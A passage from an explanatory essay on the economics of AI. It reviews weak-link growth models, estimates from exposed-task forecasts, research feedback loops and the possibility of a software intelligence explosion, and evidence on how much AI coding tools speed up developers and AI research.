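As machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on the rest. At σ = 0.3, this concentration alone should have raised the effectiveness of labour by about 2.4% a year. Jones and Tonetti calculate from official statistics that it grew by 2.3%. That leaves at most −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity combined. Almost all the growth must then have come from machines improving at the tasks they had taken over, at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

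The claim that people have barely improved since 1950 excludes the effects of better education, which the official statistics already count separately. Jones and Tonetti think today's graduates would probably not be much better than those of 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

This part of the argument also depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that businesses tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour. They defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at what people find hard, such as complex calculation, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

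If businesses had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, the machines' share of income would have fallen from 35% to almost nothing instead of rising to 42%, because spending would have shifted to the human tasks. Improving the machines further would then have had almost no effect on the economy, so in the model as much as 87% of productivity growth is lost.

The result varies a lot with the assumptions:

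| Assumption | Yearly growth from people improving and other sources | Machines' yearly lead over people | Growth lost if automation stops in 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% at most | 2.2 points at least | 57% at least |
| σ = 0.3 (baseline) | −0.1% at most | 3.6 points at least | 87% at least |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% at most | 6.2 points at least | 134% at least |
| σ = 0.3, half as much automation | 1.1% at most | 0.1 points at least | Not given |

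A loss of 134% would mean that productivity fell after 1950. In the same row, people's own improvement and all other sources of growth must have reduced productivity by 0.9% a year. Jones and Tonetti suggest that businesses might have become worse at allocating workers and machines, but it is hard to believe that this went on for 73 years. Either σ is lower than 0.5 or ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation is too high.

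The bottom row is the most worrying. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, people and other sources could account for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of yearly growth, and machines need hardly have improved faster than people. We could then learn almost nothing from the calculation about how much automation contributed. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT estimates the "key 'weak link'" in their results, and they plan to repeat the queries many times to measure the error. The instructions also need checking, because the one for motor vehicles asks ChatGPT to consider "the fraction of farms that have automated the task".

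Even with perfect data, the question of how much growth came from automation would have several answers. One answer is zero, because switching a task to a machine adds nothing at the moment of the switch. A summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk, by the doctoral student Balsinde (2026), puts automation's contribution in *Past Automation and Future AI* at "around half". Stopping automation in 1987 would have eliminated at least 20% of later productivity growth in the computer industry and 57% in motor vehicles. With a later stopping date, the losses would have less time to build up. In computers, up to 9 of the 12.8 points of annual growth may have come from sources other than task automation.

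Jones and Tonetti's accounting assumes that σ is below 1, so it isn't independent evidence for weak links. It estimates how strong their effect would be if they exist. In all three rows that give a figure, most of the growth since 1950 depended on giving machines new tasks. On this evidence, an AI that kept improving only at coding would soon stop adding much to growth.

### Is the past a good guide?

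The 2026 blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* accepts the model as a way of measuring past automation but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. The post suggests several changes to the model, most of which would raise the predicted gains.

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. But inventors have more reason to work on the tasks that limit output. If a shortage of electricians were holding back the whole economy, a robot electrician would be extremely valuable, and inventors would concentrate on building one.

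The model also assumes that either a person or a machine does each task. In practice they often work on it together. For example, a nurse with an AI assistant may look after more patients. If AI also made the remaining tasks 20% more productive, the gain from infinitely good thinking at σ = 0.3 would rise from 19% to 43%.

The post also proposes adding "digital workers", whose number would grow with investment in AI, directly relieving the shortage of human labour. Suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model with them, as the post acknowledges. The extensions show that the weak links may not stay weak, but they don't show that tasks are easy to substitute for one another.

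Bayesian Investor expects people to stop being the weak links. Jones and Tonetti list work that people may keep for decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires, with general-purpose robots doing the physical part, and argues that σ will no longer matter after that.

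This is a disagreement about how much of the economy AI will automate, which the formula doesn't predict. σ would still matter somewhat, because the blogger expects limits such as energy to replace human labour as the constraint, and σ would determine how much an energy shortage held back everything else. Unlike a shortage of electricians, though, machines could ease an energy shortage by building power stations. The evidence for the date is thin because it rests largely on METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks on a computer, which the blogger extends to physical work.

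### Forecasts from lists of exposed tasks

Other economists start with what AI can already do. They judge which tasks in each occupation it could perform or speed up (the "exposed" tasks). Then they estimate what share of the exposed tasks will be worth handing over to AI within, say, ten years, and how much money businesses will save by doing so. Suppose exposed tasks make up 20% of GDP, businesses hand over a quarter of them, and AI cuts the cost of those by 15%. The gain in output is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.75% over ten years, which is less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

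Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) predicted that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year in *AI and Growth*. According to Jones and Tonetti, they questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year.

Fairly ordinary differences of judgement can produce a disagreement of this size. In the invented example, if the exposed share rises to 50%, businesses hand over half of it and the saving doubles to 30%, the gain becomes 7.5% over ten years, ten times as much as before.

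σ matters little to these forecasts because they deal with small improvements. If AI made a third of the economy 10% more productive, output would rise by 3.0% at σ = 0.3 and 3.2% at σ = 0.75. With infinite productivity, the increases were 19% and 238%. Multiplying shares by savings therefore works well when AI makes office work somewhat cheaper, but is useless when the work becomes almost free.

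The lists also go out of date. Both forecasts rest on judgements from 2024 about which tasks AI could do and which would be worth automating. By May 2026 Jones was citing Claude Opus 4.5, a model that had outperformed every human on a two-hour coding exam set by its developer, Anthropic. A list made now should include more tasks, with larger savings on them.

More recent estimates haven't narrowed the range. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, where automation keeps spreading, American growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues past patterns, but much more if all machines improve as fast as computers have. In Inference Magazine's model, AI adds 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future. These figures aren't strictly comparable with Acemoglu's because they measure output growth and his measures only productivity growth, but that difference explains little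 of the gap between his estimate of less than 0.1 points and the highest estimate of 9.

Forecasts based on which tasks are exposed to AI also weight each task by what businesses now spend on it. Research is a small part of that spending, so a large saving on research adds little to the predicted rise in output, even though every company can use a good discovery.

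## Does automating research matter more than automating ordinary work?

Automating research could have a much larger effect than its small share of spending suggests, provided that new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. AI researchers can find ways to make AI researchers cheaper, and those cheaper researchers can then look for further savings. Automating ordinary work such as accounting also feeds back on itself, because a richer economy can buy more AI workers, but those workers need new chips and power stations, which take time to build. Better software can run on existing chips almost at once.

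### When research speeds itself up

Economists describe the link between research effort and progress with an idea production function. A common version is

improvement in A per year = R^λ · A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology and R is research effort. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues take A to be algorithmic efficiency: if developers need half as much computing power as before to train a model of a given ability, A has doubled. The exponent λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is larger the faster ideas get harder to find.

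Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, R^λ / A^β. It stays constant only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means that λ times the growth of effort equals β times the growth of technology. During steady progress, therefore, the returns to research effort are

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

If research effort has grown 20% a year and technology has grown a steady 10% a year, r is 0.5. When λ is 1, r is also the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

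Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in step with A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises with A only if λ is larger than β, in other words if r is above 1. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
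|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1.9 | 12 months | 8.6 | 6.2 | 4.5 |

At 0.5, progress continues, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. At 1.9, the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many would in theory fit into 3.6 years, though real software would reach some limit first.

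### How large is r in AI research?

Across the whole economy, r seems to be well below 1. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu cites an estimate of about 0.3. He and his colleagues found higher values in software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test each proposed change by playing it against the existing version. The team compared the number of tests with the computing power that the successful changes saved, and estimated r at slightly below 1.

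The estimates are higher for AI itself. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill used historical data to reach central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed it.

Under the formula alone, progress speeds up more slowly when r is at the lower end of its range. If λ is 1 and efficiency initially triples every year, a tenfold speed-up takes about 1.7 years at r = 1.9 but nearly five years at r = 1.2. A jump in research effort when research is automated would shorten both times. Chan and colleagues think a leading company's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ.

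Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes comparing these two growth rates as the conventional way to predict an intelligence explosion, but the method has some serious weaknesses.

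Nobody knows very well how fast algorithmic efficiency or research effort is growing. Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling each year for both, which makes r exactly 1. But the estimates of algorithmic progress they collect include 2.5 times a year for the early training of the largest models and 10 times a year for AI development as a whole. With the same growth in effort, r would be 0.8 or 2.1.

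The definition of effort also matters. Forethought measures it by the number of human researchers. But AI companies have also greatly increased their experimental compute, and under this measure any progress from the extra compute counts as the researchers' work.

The speed depends on λ as well as r. At r = 1.9, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 39% when λ is 1, but by 18% when researchers often duplicate one another's work, so that λ is 0.5.

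A related calculation by Cunningham and colleagues shows how much depends on r while people still do part of the research. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. Raising the index by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. At r = 1, progress would speed itself up only if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive, and they roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%. The required gain would fall to 13% at r = 1.2 and to 8% at r = 1.9, which the estimated 9% would already exceed. Published values of r therefore leave open whether a self-sustaining acceleration has already started.

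### Research sectors that feed one another

Chip designers use AI software, which itself runs on chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which discoveries in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. They find that these two feedbacks together can overcome diminishing returns.

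Whether growth is explosive depends on how much more the economy would add to its technologies and stocks of machines each year if all of them were raised by 1%. Growth speeds up if these yearly additions would rise by more than 1%, and slows down if they would rise by less. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition in terms of money, saying that growth is explosive when each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

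Formally, one writes down a matrix M in which the entry M_ij is the percentage rise in yearly additions to i when the level of j rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if

ρ(M) > 1

where ρ(M), the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix, measures the combined strength of all the loops.

Suppose AI does all the research in a hypothetical economy with two research sectors, software and chips. The number of chips is fixed, λ is 1, and r is only 0.6 in each sector. If software gets 1% better, the AI workforce grows by 1%, which adds 1% to the yearly improvements in both sectors. But further software ideas become harder to find, which takes 0.67% off the yearly software improvements. Better chips have the same effects, except that it is chip ideas that become harder to find and chip improvements that are reduced.

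| Effect of a 1% rise in | Software efficiency | Chip quality |
|---|---|---|
| on yearly software improvements | +0.33% | +1% |
| on yearly chip improvements | +1% | +0.33% |

If both technologies get 1% better, yearly improvements in each rise by 1.33%. So ρ(M) is 1.33 and growth accelerates, even though it would not accelerate in either sector alone.

If people do all the chip research, the loop breaks. Better chips still help software, but better software no longer helps chips. In a slightly more general version, AI does a share f of chip research and tasks keep fixed shares of the research budget. The condition then becomes

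r(software) + f · r(chips) > 1

With both values at 0.6, AI has to do more than two thirds of chip research.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity (infinite growth in the model) within six years.

This result is more demanding than the 5% figure suggests. The simulation starts with software research fully automated, so it doesn't show how long that will take or which skills it needs. The 5% itself can't contribute much. In the two-sector example it adds 0.03 to a sum that must exceed 1, so the software loop would need an r of at least 0.97. The larger model has more loops, including one through investment, but software research presumably still provides most of the feedback. Much of the uncertainty about r in AI therefore carries over to the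 six-year result. The result also depends on returns holding up through an enormous amount of progress. Bottlenecks don't overturn it if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

Ord argues that a singularity, in which ability grows towards infinity by a finite date, is harder to achieve than recent models of this kind suggest. He thinks they neglect the generation time, which is how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next. Suppose this is six months, and successive generations are 2, 4 and 16 times as good as the ones before them. Ability then grows faster than exponentially but is still finite on every date. If the generation time can't shrink towards zero, a singularity in six years is impossible, although progress within those six years could still be astonishing.

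Forethought's earlier piece *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* draws on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors. It puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50% for AI software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production is the most likely to sustain acceleration but also the slowest loop, since new chip factories take years to build.

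Money can also strengthen a feedback loop inside a single company. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, output can stand for an AI company's revenue, which pays for more chips and data. They cite such revenue growing around threefold a year, though investors still finance most of the spending. An AI company could therefore speed up its own progress without much effect on GDP.

### The case for automating ordinary work

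Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that research gets too much attention. They accept that using AI only to fully automate research and development (R&D) would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they think the same AI would add more if people used it for ordinary work.

Erdil and Barnett's evidence is American growth from 1988 to 2022, when output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year. In official statistics, R&D funded by private companies accounts for 0.2 points of this. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public R&D, bringing the total to about 20% of the growth. Investment in machines and buildings accounts for around half, and they attribute much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. Spending is also weighted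 toward capital, with about $5 trillion a year going to capital investment and $1 trillion to private R&D.

A 1% increase in all labour raises output by about 0.6%, which they think is around five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour.

I find these last two figures more favourable to research than Erdil and Barnett do.

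Increasing R&D labour by 1% costs a twentieth as much as increasing all labour by 1%, but produces about a fifth of the gain in output. The first AI workers would therefore add more to output in research than in ordinary work. As their number grows, additional workers can add more in ordinary work, because returns diminish sooner in research.

The table assumes that the effects of a 1% increase stay constant and that research laboratories get enough equipment for their new staff. It includes a higher value for research, 0.3%, which Erdil and Barnett derive from a well-known study that attributes all growth in total factor productivity to research.

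| AI workers added, relative to today's research workforce | All in research (0.12% per 1%) | All in research (0.3% per 1%) | All in ordinary work (0.6% per 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number | Output +9% | +23% | +3% |
| 20 times as many | +44% | +149% | +52% |
| 100 times as many | +74% | +299% | +193% |

With the lower value, automating ordinary work becomes more valuable at around 15 times today's research workforce, while with the higher value, automating research is still much more valuable at 100 times. So the dispute depends heavily on how much of past productivity growth came from formal research, which is very hard to measure. In practice, AI workers would do both, and companies would put too few in research because most of the benefit of a discovery goes to others.

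### Growth without AI scientists

Automating ordinary work could produce explosive growth even without automating research. In Erdil and Besiroglu's investment model, AI workers do "everything except R&D", as Besiroglu told the podcast Hear This Idea. Each could cost as much as $100,000 a year and growth could still be explosive, if the economy invested enough of its income in building more of them. But Besiroglu doubts that automating only the roughly 30% of American jobs that people can do remotely would be enough.

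Broad automation also makes it much easier for research to accelerate growth. If AI does only research, r has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. When AI does all work, the economy can double both its machines and its workers, which roughly doubles output even without new ideas, so research only has to add a little. At the economy-wide r of 0.3, doubling research effort as well eventually makes technology about 1.23 times as good, so output rises to almost 2.5 times its old level. That is more than enough to double the inputs again, so growth accelerates.

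*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, simulates this broader loop. The economy invests part of its output in chips, data centres and research on AI hardware and software. This investment increases effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks and provides more "digital workers" for the tasks already automated. Output rises, and some of the increase pays for more AI.

The model leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, so its AI systems do not discover drugs or design better batteries. Growth can still accelerate because AI takes over ordinary work and the economy keeps reinvesting the proceeds. Users can choose whether displaced workers all find other tasks or all leave the labour force, and they can add a resource, such as land, that investment cannot increase.

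GATE doesn't settle whether automating research matters more than automating ordinary work. It includes research on AI itself but leaves out most other discoveries that an AI scientist might make. It also treats labour as a single range of tasks, without separating manual from cognitive work, so it can't show whether AI would take over research before nursing or sales.

### Which would AI automate first?

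Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research, because researchers do much more than reason. They went through 14 typical tasks of medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only 6, such as writing articles and grant applications. It was enough for only one of the five most important tasks, and the other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

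AI research, by contrast, needs no tissue samples and happens mostly on computers. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several more reasons to expect early automation. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so even an expensive AI worker could be worth paying for. Few regulations require a person to do the job. Mistakes also matter less than they do in surgery, because a researcher with one brilliant idea and nine bad ones can still be very valuable.

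The reply's writer also argues that automating research could matter more strategically even if it added less to growth. A country that automated research on AI, chips and weapons might gain more power than one that automated its shops and offices. The writer also points out that Erdil and Barnett discuss the software loop but not the loop through chip technology. The writer says that Epoch's researchers have thought about the subject more, but still thinks AI research will more likely than not be "the main game".

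Erdil and Barnett also argue from history, noting that programming libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools had already automated parts of research by 2025 without dramatically accelerating science. A commenter on the reply objected that good coding tools were too new to have had their full effect. Later evidence supports that objection. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

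Ordinary businesses report much less change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine tenths of whom said that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. This is evidence against the order that Erdil and Barnett predicted, at least for AI research. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic measured its own work, and supervised work on a quarter of a company's research is far from full automation. Erdil and Barnett may still be right about medical science.

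### Faster AI research without faster economic growth

Automating AI research would do little for the economy if the AI systems it produced were mainly good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones. In the model behind this distinction, only narrow abilities feed back into AI research.

Algorithmic efficiency accelerates if two effects sum to more than 1, and neither involves AI's broad ability. The first is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. They can make the search easier, or harder if the easy ideas have gone. The second effect is indirect, because better algorithms increase AI's narrow ability, which speeds up the search.

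For broad ability to accelerate too, the sum has to stay above 1 after adding a term for changes in the pass-through, the percentage by which broad ability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. If the pass-through falls quickly enough, this term is negative and outweighs the acceleration. Suppose the sum is 1.2 and the extra term is −0.4, which brings the total to 0.8:

| Algorithmic efficiency | Its annual growth | Pass-through | Annual growth of broad ability |
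|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.200 | 10% |
| 10 | 79% | 0.080 | 6.3% |
| 100 | 126% | 0.032 | 4.0% |

The company with these algorithms would see its research go faster and faster. Its customers would see AI improve more slowly every year.

A shortage of data could cause such a fall. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and quickly see whether it got faster. Chan and colleagues note that progress in fields such as biology may depend on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive. Better algorithms might then produce an AI that beats every human at optimising code but has learned little about running a clinic, because nobody has collected the data to teach it.

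Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that narrow and broad ability are not cleanly separated. An acceleration in tasks with easily checked answers would probably include much of mathematics and programming, both of which have uses outside AI companies. Progress there could also spill over into work that is harder to check, though how far is uncertain and difficult to measure in advance. On the tests that make up the Epoch Capabilities Index, ability has so far risen by a fairly constant amount each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor, which gives no sign that the spillover is shrinking. But good test results have not always made people more productive at work, so the index could keep rising steadily while the economic value of each extra point declined.

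## Would automating code writing speed up AI research?

AI wrote a few percent of the code at Anthropic in early 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. If writing code had been the main thing holding researchers back, AI progress should by now be several times faster. So far the gains look real but much smaller.

### Why start with code?

To test an idea, an AI researcher has to write a program, run it, find out why it failed and run it again. The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that automating this routine could speed up research a great deal, even if AI never has a good research idea of its own. The routine takes up much of a researcher's time, so saving hours on it brings results sooner.

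Code writing is also unusually easy to train AI on. A program passes or fails its tests within minutes, whereas it may take months to find out whether a research idea was good. Researchers write code at a keyboard, so an AI company can record what its own staff type and train its models to imitate them.

Training quickly made models better at coding. In SWE-bench, a standard test, a model must fix a real program using a real bug report. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from solving a few percent of the problems to nearly all of them in two years. Anthropic also asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

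These results probably overstate AI's ability as a researcher. Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original program left. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that most tests measure software engineering and few measure how well AI chooses research ideas, so AI's lead in coding may partly reflect what people have chosen to test. Even within coding, Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people at making programs more efficient but still fail most complex debugging problems.

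### What researchers said in 2024

For *Automation of AI R&D*, an Epoch AI report, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers and engineers questions such as how much research time coding takes. All eight said engineering and debugging took a lot of time. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses were extremely important, but these tasks seemed to take little dedicated time. Senior people spent less time on code, mainly because they managed others who wrote it.

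Owen asked researchers what would change if AI could carry out a well-defined experiment by itself. One thought this would automate work that takes up 60% of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". A third guessed that debugging took about 70% of the time spent on coding. These were all estimates from memory, and Owen suggests recording researchers' screens to get better ones.

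Some of the eight doubted that automated coding would help much even if it worked. If the AI was unreliable, somebody would have to inspect everything it wrote. One researcher argued that in really new work, you find out which decisions you are making by writing the code yourself, and you need to remember those decisions when something goes wrong. Another thought an AI assistant could make researchers at most 20–50% more productive, and called even that optimistic.

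The two most optimistic researchers expected AI agents to be able to write code and run experiments from a plain-English description within five years. Anthropic says Claude already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. If so, this took less than two years.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five more researchers. They imagined a company that replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Most named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit, and one said that experiments were already waiting for computing power. Because the scenario automated all of the company's thinking, they would presumably have expected a smaller speedup from automating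 only code writing.

Small experiments were the exception, because the main constraint on them was usually the time it took to write the code. Faster coding would let researchers try many more of them. But some methods work only in large models. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it helps GPT-4.

Thirteen people are a very small sample, and Forethought found its five through professional contacts who mostly expected fast progress. The job they discussed has also changed a lot since then.

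### Amdahl's law

A simple formula turns these guesses about time into a prediction. If coding takes a share p of the time on a project and AI makes it s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law describes how much faster a whole project goes when only part of it speeds up. If coding takes 40% of the project's time and becomes instant, the other 60% remains, so the project goes 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast.

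| Share of time spent on coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |

Once coding is ten times as fast, the share of research time spent on coding matters much more than how good the AI is. If that share is 40%, making coding instant would speed up research only slightly more. *AI 2027* assumes that its superhuman coder makes AI research 5 times as fast. Under this formula, coding would have to take up at least 80% of research time. Only the most code-heavy jobs in Owen's interviews come close to that.

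### What the law leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same kind of project with the same mix of tasks, only more of them. If code were almost free, researchers would have good reason to work differently. Someone who used to read thousands of a model's answers by hand might have AI write a program to sort them. A team that used to argue for a week about which two ideas to test could test twenty instead.

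METR (2026) uses a formula that allows for this:

U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the factor by which a researcher's output rises, g is how many times faster coding has become, β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. The formula assumes that researchers divide their time optimally. When σ is 0, code can't replace any other work, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5, if coding took 40% of the time before AI, making it instant multiplies output by 2.8, compared with 1.67 under Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, output can grow without limit as coding gets faster.

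Amdahl's law can also overestimate the speed-up, because automating one task may add work to another. Suppose AI eliminates the 40% of project time spent on coding, but checking its code takes an extra 10% of the original total. The project then takes 70% of its original time, and the speed-up falls from 1.67 to 1.43. If the extra checking took 40%, there would be no speed-up.

### How much code AI writes

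In 2024, Google's chief executive said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, according to Forethought's interview report. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite Alphabet, Google's parent company, as saying the share was 50% by early 2026.

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% refers to lines of code that its engineers merge, or add to the company's main programs. The share depends heavily on which code is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and estimated that AI then wrote only about 50% of merged lines. The share was probably closer to 90% if one included all useful code, such as scripts used once and discarded.

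The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of speed. If AI writes 80% of a company's code, the company could be producing five times as much code as before, or the same amount with its engineers no longer typing it themselves. Anthropic therefore also reports the lines of code merged per engineer per day. This number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and had risen to 8 times that level by the second quarter of 2026.

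Anthropic adds that 8 is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the additional code does work that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But the fixes were presumably worth less than four years of an engineer's time if Anthropic wasn't willing to spend that long on them.

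METR's formula gives a rough way to convert the 8 into a gain in research. A large increase in code can come from a large speed-up in coding or from researchers shifting their projects towards code, and METR shows that around a factor of 8 these possibilities lead to nearly the same answer. The following figures come from putting different time shares into the formula, with σ anywhere between 0.5 and 2:

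| Share of time spent on coding before AI | Rise in a researcher's output if code rises 8 times |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2–2.3 times |
| 60% | 3.4–3.6 times |
| 80% | 5.3–5.5 times |

So the result hardly depends on σ but depends heavily on how much time people used to spend coding. It also assumes each new line of code is as useful as an old one. If the amount of useful code had only tripled, someone who used to spend 40% of their time coding would produce about 1.6 times as much research.

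Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Technical workers in a METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

Epoch AI looked for similar gains at OpenAI by examining the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor made changes estimated to take more than 24 hours to reproduce. This finding depends on how accurately the models estimate human programming time.

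### From code to finished software

More code helps only if somebody can use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that had given its programmers a "2x mandate". AI came to write about 90% of the company's pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues check before they join the main program. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to check.

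The company kept up without reviewing faster. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of the same size by the same author.

Some evidence suggests that skipping human review did not let in a lot of bad code. The number of changes per developer rose by a factor of 1.8, while the number later undone rose by a factor of 1.4, so the proportion undone fell. This counts only mistakes that somebody noticed. Anthropic also calls human code review a new bottleneck. Its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, which suggests that AI can take over part of the checking.

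The broadest evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where most programmers share their work. The study compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Both had to be about equally active over the previous 12 weeks and active on the day of adoption. Otherwise the comparison would credit AI with the burst of work that comes with starting a new project.

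Developers who had taken up all the tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, increased their output by very different amounts depending on where in the process one measures it:

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
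| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links, because people still review the code, decide what belongs in a release and prepare it for users. The pattern fits a very low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. If the two had equal weight at one stage, doubling the code would raise that stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

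Even the 30% may be an overestimate of the benefit. In the four large app stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, the number of new apps mostly went up, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either the extra apps weren't very good or people hadn't found them yet.

These numbers are harder to apply to AI research. A research program doesn't need customers and often doesn't need to be released. A scientist may run it once, read the result and delete it, so some of the weak links in commercial software don't apply. But research has other weak links, since somebody still has to wait for the experiment and work out what the result means. The study also leaves out software that companies keep private, which includes most of what AI companies write. Still, the gap between 17.3 times the lines and 1.3 times the releases is a strong reason not to treat Anthropic's eightfold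 increase as an eightfold increase in research.

### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial could in principle settle how much faster AI makes programmers. METR ran one in early 2025, and *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI.

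METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025. They knew their own programs very well, which left AI less to contribute, and those tools were much weaker than today's.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. AI may have made no difference for either group, since the confidence intervals run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new recruits.

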